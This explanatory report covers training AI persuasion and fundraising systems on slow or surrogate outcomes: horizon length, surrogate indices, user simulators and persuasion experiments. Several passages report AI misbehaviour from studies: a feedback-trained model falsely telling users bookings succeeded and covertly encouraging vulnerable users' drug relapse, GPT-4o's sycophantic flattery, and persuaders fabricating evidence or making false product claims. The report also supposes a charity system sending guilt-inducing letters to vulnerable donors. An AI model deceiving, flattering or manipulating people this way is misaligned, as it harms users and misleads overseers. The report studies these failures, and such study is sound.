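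Renewals are fairly common. About 30% of the American public television donors gave again within a year. But over a year a donor may lose a job, move house or hear from a dozen other charities, so a single message probably has only a small effect on the decision. Detecting a change from 30% to 31% takes about 34,000 people per version. Detecting a change half that size takes roughly four times as many, about 134,000. Random assignment keeps the other influences from systematically favouring one version, but it doesn't make the message's effect larger.

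A learning system doesn't have to meet this standard for every comparison. It can act on weak evidence and correct itself later, and it can combine evidence from messages that share features. But by the formula, a message judged by gifts still provides about a twelfth as much information as the same message judged by replies, if the improvement in both is 10%.

### One result for twenty messages

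If the system exchanges 20 messages with a donor and then receives one gift, the simplest form of training gives all 20 messages equal credit. A clumsy remark in a successful conversation therefore becomes more likely, and a good question in a failed one becomes less likely. These errors eventually cancel because good questions appear more often in successful conversations, but this can take a great many conversations.

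In a simple model, each of the 20 messages adds a random amount to the final result, all with the same variance, and the wording of a message affects only its own amount. If the system judges a change to one message by the final result, the variation from all 20 messages obscures the effect, whereas a separate reward for each message leaves only that message's variation. The required sample grows in proportion to the variance, so learning from the final result takes 20 times as many conversations. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes the same effect in reinforcement learning generally, where longer tasks make the estimated updates noisier and reducing that noise takes proportionally more samples.

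In real conversations, a question in the second message may not help until the fifteenth. Training methods therefore usually credit a message with all the rewards that follow it, which captures delayed effects but reintroduces some of the noise. Finding a sensible reward for each turn is harder, because donors don't score messages as they read them.

### Rewarding changes in belief

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, could take these rewards from the listener's state of mind because the listener was a language model. A smaller model had to persuade it while it played people with hidden psychological profiles, such as a hospital doctor attached to a protocol he had helped develop.

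After each of the listener's replies, the researchers made a temporary copy of the conversation and used it to ask the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the listener felt more open to the proposal than before. They scored each answer as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and averaged the three scores. The persuader never saw the questions. Its reward for the turn was half the change in the average. These rewards add up to half the total change from start to finish, so the persuader can't get more reward by prolonging the conversation.

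The persuader also received a reward at the end: 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A third model adjusted this by up to 2 points either way, based on the quality of the persuader's strategy. The researchers then used 120 new scenarios to test persuaders trained on different combinations of rewards.

| Training reward | Full acceptance |
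|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 5.0% |
| Belief changes only | 19.2% |
| Final decision only | 24.2% |
| Final decision and strategy score | 35.8% |
| The same, plus belief changes at weight 0.5 | 52.5% |
| The same, plus belief changes at weight 1 | 30.0% |

With 120 scenarios, each figure is uncertain by up to nine percentage points either way. The gap between 35.8% and 52.5% is probably real, though another training run might make it larger or smaller.

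Part of the benefit came from conversations the system could not otherwise have learned from. The training method compares four conversations from the same scenario and reinforces whatever the better ones did. When all four earned the same final reward, the method had no better conversation to reinforce. These ties occurred in 21% of groups when the system trained on final rewards alone, and in about 35% late in training. At weight 0.5, ties were less common, and the belief rewards still differed between conversations in 83% of the tied groups.

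In one test conversation, a lab manager had to persuade a senior scientist to replicate a result before publication. Two of the five turns together earned 96% of the belief reward. In one, the manager proposed a concrete 30-day plan, and in the other, the manager handed the decision back to the scientist. Rewarding only the final acceptance would have given all five turns equal credit.

The drop to 30% at the higher weight happened because belief changes hardly distinguish full from conditional acceptance. They averaged a total of 0.48 in conversations that ended in full acceptance and 0.46 in those that ended in conditional acceptance. Spelling out who would do what by when was the move most strongly associated with acceptance, but it earned the lowest belief reward. Open questions about the listener's concerns earned the highest, though they had no clear connection with acceptance. A persuader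 that learned mainly from belief changes was poor at getting a decision, although it became good at making the listener receptive.

Liu and colleagues did not test the trained persuader on people. A developer also can't apply the method directly to human donors, because nobody can copy a donor mid-conversation and measure the probability of a "yes". The developer would have to ask people how each message changes their beliefs, or train a reward model to predict this.

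### Effective horizon length

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, combined several of these difficulties in one quantity. She was estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. She defined a task's effective horizon length as the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell with a given confidence whether a small change to it made its performance better or worse. As AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* recounts, she expected horizons to be longer where feedback is sparse or noisy and where actions take a long time to play out. She measured the horizon in subjective seconds, a subjective second being roughly the experience a person has in one second. Her formula was

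training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length. K × P^α is the number of horizons' worth of data that a model with P adjustable numbers needs, where K and α are constants estimated from past experiments. Training cost is therefore proportional to H. Cotra applied the formula to a model, smaller than a mouse's brain, that would learn to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does. Training it would cost about $200 million with a horizon of one hour and about $56,000 with a horizon of one second. For AI that could transform the economy, she thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible, and she called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

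In the donor example, if reading and writing one message counts as a minute of experience, comparing two letters by their replies takes 12,800 messages, or about nine days of experience. Comparing them by gifts takes about 157,000 messages, or 109 days. These figures count only processing time. The model needn't compute anything while a donor decides, so the outcome delay affects how long training takes in calendar time, while the effective horizon affects how much computation it needs. Cotra noted that calendar time could also become a problem. With horizons of several years, developers would have to run the model faster than real time and get only a tiny proportion of its data from people.

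She also gave reasons why effective horizons might be shorter than they look, and some of them apply well to persuasion. Most of what a customer-service agent must learn, such as writing sensible sentences and answering the customer's last question, doesn't depend on how the call ends. The lessons that do depend on distant outcomes may be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre long-term strategy. A fundraising system might learn nearly everything from donors' replies and need renewal data only to decide how many reminders to send.

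Later experiments support parts of her account. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that, in a toy task with handwritten digits, the number of samples needed had a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon. Lengthening the horizon therefore raised the number of samples less than proportionally, though the test left out the effect of sparse rewards. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) examined systems that learn from stored records. Many levelled off well below the best possible performance even with 1,000 times the usual amount of data, and shortening the horizon helped. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* varied the number of actions a task required while keeping the decision rules the same. Longer versions made training unstable, and letting the model combine several actions into one step made it stable again. Models trained on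 short versions could also handle longer ones.

Meanwhile, AI systems have become able to complete very long software tasks. The usual measure is the "time horizon" used by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the amount of human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). It is easy to confuse with Cotra's term. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. For software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026. A commenter on the post attributed part of the AI systems' success to how easily such tasks break into smaller pieces.

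The length of a task is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to train for. A program that would take a person months to write may have hundreds of parts, and a machine can test each one in minutes. A charity can also divide a year's correspondence with a donor into single messages, but it has no similarly quick way to test whether one message made the donor more likely to renew.

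## Using short-term signals in place of slow outcomes

A charity that doesn't want to wait a year for renewals can train its system on a short-term signal, such as replies. The system could then complete about 300 rounds a year instead of one. Statisticians call such a signal a surrogate. Doctors use one when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because it takes much longer to learn whether patients survive.

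A good surrogate has to predict the outcome both in past data and after training changes how the system writes. A signal that predicted gifts in response to the old letters may not do so for the new ones.

### When a reply can stand in for a gift

Suppose that 20% of donors reply to the charity's usual letter. Of those who reply, 8% give within 30 days, compared with 0.5% of those who don't, so 2% of all donors give. The charity then tries two new letters. One describes a project in more detail, and more donors write back with questions. The other ends by asking whether the last letter arrived and says a yes or no is fine.

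| Letter | Replies | Gifts predicted from replies | Actual gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual letter | 20% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Project details | 25% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| "Did my last letter arrive?" | 40% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

The third letter doubles the replies, but the extra people who answer are only being polite, and they give no more often than before. A system rewarded for replies would settle on this letter, and the charity would predict a 75% rise in gifts from its old figures. But the share of repliers who give has fallen from 8% to about 4%. The charity can't be sure of this drop until the 30 days are up, and by then the system has completed about 25 more rounds of learning to get replies.

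Replies had predicted gifts because interested donors both reply and give. The letter about the project made more people interested, but the third letter only made more people reply.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out what must be true for a signal to replace an outcome. Its surrogacy condition, which goes back to the statistician Ross Prentice, requires that once the charity knows a donor's signal, knowing which letter she received doesn't further help predict whether she will give. The third letter breaks this condition because a reply to it is weaker evidence of a future gift than a reply to the usual letter. A letter that annoyed people would also break it if the annoyance reduced gifts but didn't affect replies.

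Their comparability condition requires the signal to predict the outcome equally well in the old records and in the group that gets the new letters. Records from people who have given for years may be a poor guide to people who gave once after an earthquake. The charity must also compare the letters fairly, for example by choosing at random who gets which letter.

When surrogacy fails, the short-term signal can improve while the long-term outcome gets worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this "surrogate paradox" could arise in a subscription business, and the same could happen to a charity. Suppose half the charity's donors are committed and half are wavering. A chatty new letter raises the reply rate among committed donors from 30% to 50% but leaves their renewal rate at 50%. Among wavering donors,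 the reply rate falls from 10% to 8% and the renewal rate from 10% to 6%. Overall, the reply rate rises from 20% to 29%, while the renewal rate falls from 30% to 28%.

### Combining several signals

One signal rarely captures everything that a letter does, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the slow outcome from all the quick signals together. The charity would fit the prediction on past donors whose signals and renewals it already knows. It would then run an experiment with new letters, record the signals, and calculate a predicted renewal rate for each group. The difference between the groups is the estimated long-term effect. In the simplest version,

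estimated effect on the outcome = sum over all signals of (weight of the signal × effect on the signal)

If a visit to the donation page adds 10 percentage points to the chance of renewal and a reply adds 3, a letter that raises the visit rate by 2 points and the reply rate by 5 raises the renewal rate by an estimated 0.35 points.

An index that combines several short-term signals is harder to game than one based on a single signal. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which an index based only on clicks would overrate because many of the clicks come from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would correct some of the error, because people who clicked out of curiosity soon leave. But this helps only as long as nobody optimises for time on the website as well. A system trained on both signals would be rewarded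 for finding pages that people read for a long time, even if they buy nothing.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, with nine years of results. They hid the later years and tried to predict the average effect over all nine from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments. They learned the weights from 13,725 people at three other sites in California. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The index predicted 1.1 points from one quarter of data and 6.1 points from six quarters. Averaging the effect over those six quarters gave 11.7 points, because the programme's early benefits later faded.

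The index cut the wait from nine years to eighteen months, which is still long. Its signals were also early parts of the outcome itself. A person's employment in the second year is part of her employment over nine years, whereas a reply isn't part of a renewal.

The charity also can't check the surrogacy condition from the quick signals alone. Athey and colleagues could test it in Riverside because they had all nine years of data, and it clearly failed when they used signals from only the first nine months or less. They suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. That works for job-training programmes because they resemble one another, but a learning system keeps searching for letters unlike those it sent before, so an index validated on last year's letters may not apply to this year's.

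### What online companies have found

Companies that run websites and apps face this problem thousands of times a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects the views of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, and these views are fairly encouraging overall about short-term signals. The experts agreed that the short-run and long-run effects of a change usually have the same sign. The early value of the outcome itself, such as first-week visits when the goal is visits over six months, is often hard to beat as a predictor.

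Some of the best evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reviews 200 experiments in which the company showed different versions of its service to randomly chosen users. In 95% of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The paper concludes that the extra experiments a company can run with a shorter cycle are probably worth more than the reliability it loses. Similarly, a learning system can tolerate some wrong updates if faster feedback lets it make many more updates overall.

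However, the exceptions matter a lot for persuasion. Facebook removed several quality checks, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. In another experiment, people who were sent fewer notifications spent less time on Facebook than the comparison group at first, but more after a year. In both cases the more insistent approach got a quick response but tired people over time. The Danish charity's reminder, which raised both gifts and unsubscriptions, may have had the same effect.

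The 95% figure may also overstate how well short-term signals would work as a training target. People designed the changes tested in those experiments, usually because they thought the changes would improve the service, whereas reinforcement learning favors whatever raises the signal. Sigerson and colleagues give an example they call "metric gaming". A team notices that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification on day 7. Activity on day 7 goes up but no longer predicts activity on day 60. A training algorithm could find the same trick without anyone intending it.

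The signal can be too short-term even without gaming. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target, and judged them by revenue over 18 months. A rule learned from a surrogate index beat the company's existing practice, but rules learned directly from revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat it. The index performed about as well as a rule learned from the full 18 months, although this last comparison had little statistical power.

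### Learning a little more each day

A learner can use both quick signals and slow outcomes by starting with a guess about the outcome and improving it every day as more of the result comes in. Spotify does this when it recommends podcasts. It wants to suggest shows that listeners will return to over the next 60 days, but a new show has no 60-day record.

The method in *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) learns from past shows how listening on each day relates to listening on the other days. This gives it an initial range of estimates for a new show. If many people come back on day 2, the estimate rises a little. If they are still coming back on day 10, it rises further and the range narrows. The method then uses Thompson sampling, recommending each show with a probability roughly equal to its estimated chance of being the best. A show with a wide range gets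 some recommendations because it might be excellent, but loses them if listening on later days is disappointing.

The researchers simulated the choice among 200 shows using records of real listeners. A learner that treated a return on day 2 as the whole reward did badly and kept falling further behind. A learner that waited for the full 60 days did about as badly until day 60, and then improved. The method with daily updates did almost as well as a hypothetical learner that received all 60 days of data at once. In theory, delay does the most harm when payoffs change. When one show left the catalogue and a new one arrived every day, the method with daily updates had less than half the regret of the day-2 and 60-day learners. By the time the 60-day learner had its results, the shows they described were gone.

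Spotify then tested the idea on real listeners for two months, comparing it with a system that learned only from complete 60-day records. For recently released shows, each recommendation led to over 50% more listening in the following 60 days. Across all shows, the gain was 7% in days of listening and over 10% in minutes. Slightly fewer people tried a new show, so a company judging only by that short-term measure would have rejected the better system.

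A charity could similarly update its forecast of a renewal after a reply on day 1, a gift on day 12 and an opened newsletter in month 4. But it would have three disadvantages compared with Spotify. First, the method relies on knowing how early and late behaviour are related, and when Zhang and colleagues replaced that knowledge with an uninformed guess, it did no better than waiting. Second, listening accumulates daily, so after 30 days Spotify has already seen half the period it measures, whereas a donor may show no sign of whether they'll renew until the year ends. Third, Spotify's system chooses among podcasts that other people made and can't change them to bring listeners back on day 2, but a language model can rewrite a letter to get a reply on day 1, which can destroy the relationship between early replies and renewal that the forecast depends on.

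### Opinions as a training signal

Persuasion has a quick signal that fundraising lacks, because a developer can ask people what they think. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes argues that persuasion suits machine learning because the interactions are short and feedback is plentiful. A developer could pay people to chat with an AI system and then report their opinions. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats.

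Barnes's budget would buy enough data to compare many versions of a persuader. Suppose people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their prior opinions. Detecting a one-point difference between two versions would then take about 6,400 people per version, at about $21,000 per version, so the budget would pay for testing more than 4,600 versions. With enough participants online at once, a developer could finish a round of chats within a day.

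Barnes called an opinion given straight after the conversation "not an ideal reward signal", because the change may not last and people don't always believe what they say they believe. She suggested follow-up surveys and measuring how people behave later. She thought that even a reward based on opinions several days later would make the learning problem much easier than acting in the world for years. She added that a persuader may not need lasting effects from any one conversation if people come to trust it and return before the effect wears off.

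Commenters in online debates have argued the opposite, that developers can't train persuasion the way they train mathematics because nobody can measure at scale how persuasive a particular reply was. In their view, attention on social media is no substitute for such a measure. One commenter had seen no progress towards superhuman persuasion since about GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, despite rapid progress in other areas.

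*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested both claims almost directly. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models that tried to change their minds. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

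The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. In later experiments, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This amounts to a single round of learning from real people, applied when choosing a reply. It isn't full reinforcement learning, because the weights of the model writing the replies stayed the same.

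| Method | Models | Change in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | Open models | +2.32 points |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | Frontier models | +0.63 points |
| Imitating about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations | Open models | +0.26 points (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | All | +2.29 points |

Researchers can therefore measure persuasion at scale, at least for stated opinions. The reward model, trained on nine-minute chats, raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues think frontier models gained less because their replies vary less, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Training that changed the weights could go beyond the replies a model already tends to write, so these gains may understate how much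 a model could learn from the signal.

But the gains are modest for such a large amount of data. A one-line instruction to use facts and evidence, which required no training, did about as well as the reward model did for open models. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's general training after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart in changing political opinions, which OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to improve. Nobody has shown what 50 rounds of this kind of training would do.

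The researchers also asked some participants for their opinions again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained, so the immediate effect was about two and a half times the lasting one. A learner that relies on immediate answers would still pick the best approach if every approach faded at the same rate, but it may choose wrongly if the rates differ. An argument that moves people 10 points and keeps 30% of its effect leaves 3 points after a month, while one that moves them 8 points and keeps 50% leaves 4. The follow-up was part of the first experiment, before the reward model existed, so the extra points gained by using the reward model could fade faster or slower than the rest.

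When the reward model chose the replies of open models, opinions moved, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers estimated that about 30% of claims were inaccurate for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, compared with 16% on average. Large numbers of relevant-sounding claims persuaded people, and models that made many claims got more of them wrong. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

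A reward based on immediate opinion doesn't penalise factual errors, because few people check a claim during a nine-minute chat. But a donor who later reads that the charity's figures were false may never give again. Accuracy therefore helps build lasting trust in a way that the quick signal doesn't measure.

### Training on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update added a quick signal to the model's training, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The resulting model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

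OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the small group of users who tried the new model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. However, the trial measured much the same thing as the training had rewarded. If a model has learned to get approval by flattering people, a trial that measures approval will make the flattery look like an improvement. A larger trial of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

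The button may not have been the only cause. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, and OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. But in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which takes longer to measure.

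GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because it affected so many people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) showed that the same kind of training can also produce manipulation that most users never see. They took a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. In each round, they trained the model to behave more as it had in the conversations users rated best and less as it had in those they rated worst.

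Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking system failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and immediately gave it a good rating. It also learned to encourage people who wanted to return to drugs. In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, but notes on each user's character let the model recognise them. It learned to manipulate those users while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

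The usual safeguards did little. Mixing in safety training data barely reduced the harm in the therapy-like conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

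These users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. It shows that a few such users are enough for a model to learn the behaviour if it can recognise them. A charity's system has access to each donor's history. Suppose 2% of donors are lonely or confused and give whenever a letter makes them feel guilty. On a list of 100,000, that is 2,000 people, and a system rewarded for gifts would gain by sending them such letters while writing politely to the other 98,000. The charity would see a rise in gifts and few complaints.

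### Asking for feedback after the outcome

Some of these failures happen because people give their rating before they know how things turned out. A user who wrongly believes her flight is booked is pleased until she gets to the airport and learns that it isn't. A developer could wait until then to ask for her rating, but that brings back the delay. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the outcome instead and asking for the rating afterwards.

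Researchers trained shopping assistants that knew the features of three products, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. A language model played the customers, who had to ask about these features, and rated the assistants. When customers gave ratings at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but their purchases got worse, because the assistant learned to claim features that the products lacked. In the alternative method, the simulated customer decided what to buy and found out whether the product met the requirement before rating the assistant. That assistant learned to admit when no product was suitable.

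The researchers then tried both assistants on 200 real people.

| Measure | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once buyers knew what they had bought (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants scored almost the same on the quick measure. The differences between them appeared only when people learned what they had bought, so no number of ratings collected at the end of the chat would have identified the better one.

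The method works because the assistant's claims can't influence the simulated outcome. The simulator checks whether the television has 8K resolution without using the conversation, so a false promise can win over the customer but doesn't change the result. Liang and colleagues stress that the method works even when the simulator makes mistakes, since the assistant still gains nothing by distorting what the customer expects.

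A donor's renewal depends on how she felt about the letters and whether she still trusts the charity a year later, neither of which appears in a table of product features. A simulator would have to predict her reaction from the text of the letters, so the system writing them could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator underestimated how much donors resent pressure, the system would learn to pressure them, and the charity would lose real donors before it discovered the error.

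## Practising on simulated people

A developer can avoid waiting for people to respond by training the system with a user simulator, a model (now usually a language model) that plays the human side of an interaction. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts user simulators among "text world models", which take a situation and a possible action and predict in words what would happen next. For the charity, the action is a letter and the prediction is the donor's reply.

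Practising on simulated people predates today's chatbots. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) describes dialogue systems that learned from different simulators. Paid workers then talked to the systems and rated them. Language models have since made simulators far more fluent. Some people in online debates about AI persuasion argue that anyone with an accurate simulation of a person could test a thousand arguments on it and keep whichever works, which would make persuasion an ordinary optimisation problem. Whether this would work depends on how accurate the simulation is.

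### One round of practice

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight practice environments for language models, including one for persuasion. A round there works like this:

1. A prompt gives the simulator an opinion on a controversial statement and an argument for it. The simulator starts at "Strongly Agree", with instructions to be critical but open to compelling evidence.
2. The policy writes an argument against the statement. The simulator produces some private reasoning, a public reply and its new position on a seven-step scale that ends at "Strongly Disagree". The conversation can last up to 16 turns.
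3. The program converts the change of position into a score. Each step towards disagreement earns a sixth of a point, so moving the simulator from "Strongly Agree" to neutral earns 0.5.
4. The training algorithm compares eight conversations that started from the same statement and reinforces the moves in the better ones.

Each update used 128 tasks with eight conversations apiece, so 1,024 conversations could run in parallel.

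The charity's simulator might play a retired teacher who gave £30 after a flood and has ignored two letters since. The policy would have access to the correspondence but not the teacher's full profile, and would score 1 if the simulated teacher decided to give. The charity could also rewind the conversation and try a different sixth message, which it couldn't do with a real donor. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of control when they copied a simulated listener mid-conversation to measure its beliefs.

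### How much time this saves

Simulation leaves the update delay in place, but it removes the reply delay because the simulator answers in seconds at any hour. It also appears to remove the outcome delay, since a simulated donor can decide about a gift, or even next year's renewal, as soon as the conversation ends.

A simulated conversation takes roughly 32 seconds if each side writes eight messages of 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) at 100 tokens a second. The average chat in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments took nine minutes, about 17 times as long. The estimate also assumes that an update takes two minutes, much less than Cursor's five hours, because a model that practises on simulators doesn't have to go back into public use between rounds. The table compares whole rounds of 1,024 conversations, assuming the developer has enough hardware to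 run all the simulated ones at once.

| What a round with people waits for | Length of the round | Speed-up from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-minute chats, everyone online at once | 11 minutes | 4 times |
| Nine-minute chats, 50 people at a time | 3.2 hours | 75 times |
| Email replies | 1 day | about 570 times |
| Gifts | 30 days | about 17,000 times |
| Renewals | 1 year | about 207,000 times |

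The speed-up in the top row is small because the update takes up most of the simulated round. With a five-hour update it would almost disappear.

Simulation also saves the developer from finding and paying so many people. UserRL's five training environments contained 2,686 tasks, and the training went through them 15 times. If every pass covered every task, the training involved about 315 updates and 322,000 conversations. Holding that many nine-minute conversations with people would have cost nearly $1 million at the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed. With 50 people at a time, the conversations would have taken six weeks of round-the-clock work, while the simulated version takes 13 hours on the assumptions above.

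The speed-ups for gifts and renewals are the largest in the table but the least certain. A simulated donor's renewal is a prediction that a real donor would renew, and getting that prediction 207,000 times sooner helps the charity only if it is accurate.

### Models that learned to persuade models

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to change the opinions of a larger one, Llama-3.1-8B, on claims taken largely from online debates. The larger model gave its position on a seven-point scale, and the persuader earned a reward for moving it in the intended direction. They then tried the persuader on two models from other developers. The table shows the average shift in points after three rounds of argument for one of their two training algorithms; the other gave similar results.

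| Model on the receiving end | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the training partner) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The persuader had therefore learned more than the quirks of its training partner, although the gain on Qwen was small. But the differences between receivers were much larger than the effect of training. Even the untrained persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama, and the results don't show which of them a person resembles.

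In the study, 45 people read 149 transcripts and judged whether the receiving model's changes of mind were reasonable. A model other than the trained persuader did the persuading in those transcripts, and nobody tested the trained persuader on a person.

Qian and colleagues also tested persuasion only between models. Training raised a small model's score from 0.40 to between 0.45 and 0.58, depending on how they calculated the rewards. They trained it against one simulator and tested it against another, GPT-4o, so the gains carried over between models. But they used only 42 test tasks, and some of the scores look odd. GPT-4o scored 0.38 as a persuader, while the smaller and generally weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 0.53. That may be chance, or the simulated listener may be persuaded by things that don't persuade people.

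The study also tested its two trained models with real people in two guessing games. In one, where the model has to work out what the other player is thinking of, the larger model scored 0.56 with a simulated player and 0.78 with people, and the smaller model's score was higher with people by a similar amount. The simulator answered only "yes", "no" or "maybe", whereas people gave hints because they wanted the model to guess correctly. The result is therefore encouraging for cooperative tasks, but someone deciding whether to part with money has no such reason to help.

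Practice of this kind can also teach dishonesty. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examines persuaders rewarded only for shifting the receiver's beliefs. They were supposed to choose evidence from a supplied set, so fabrications were easy to spot. Training made several undesirable tactics, including fabricating evidence, substantially more common.

### Testing the result on people

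*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether practice with simulated users carries over to real people. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant with the same algorithm and automated judges, and changed only the simulator. Some simulators were ordinary language models instructed to act like a user. Another was a model fine-tuned (trained further) on the messages people had typed in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. In each simulated conversation, the user had a goal that the assistant couldn't see. Two judge models were given the goal and scored the finished conversation from 0 to 10.

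Then 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply at each turn. The researchers also ran a larger automated comparison using requests from real users.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant, automated test | Wins, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
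| Role-playing model with real opening messages | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-playing model with varied personas | 61.3% | not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on human messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People had no detectable preference for the assistant that had practised on the plain role-playing model, even though its score with that model had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 during training. With the fine-tuned simulator, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. A developer who tracked only the training score would have overestimated how much the practice helped with real people.

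Using a more capable model to play the user did not significantly improve results either. Larger fine-tuned simulators did help, and the assistant trained with the largest one won 75% of the automated comparisons. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a typical person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model captures more of the variety in human messages.

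The task was to help users with writing, and the reward came from judges of quality rather than from anything the user later did. The study still shows that practice on simulated people can produce an improvement that real people notice, provided the simulator has first learned from real people.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

Roboticists use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the difference between how a machine performs in simulation and in the world. The most thorough measurement for conversation comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They took 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, and had 451 people play the customer. They then had 31 simulators play the same customers with the same AI agent. GPT-4o shows the typical differences:

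| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Real customers leave out details and get annoyed, while simulated ones tend to give their name, email address and order number in the first message and politely suggest another way when an AI agent makes a mistake. This made the agent's job easier, and it succeeded up to 77.8% of the time with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people.

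To compare a simulator with people on one kind of behaviour, the researchers calculated

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. Such scores are averaged within four groups of behaviours. The overall score combines these four averages with measures of how well the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings matched. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7 overall, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

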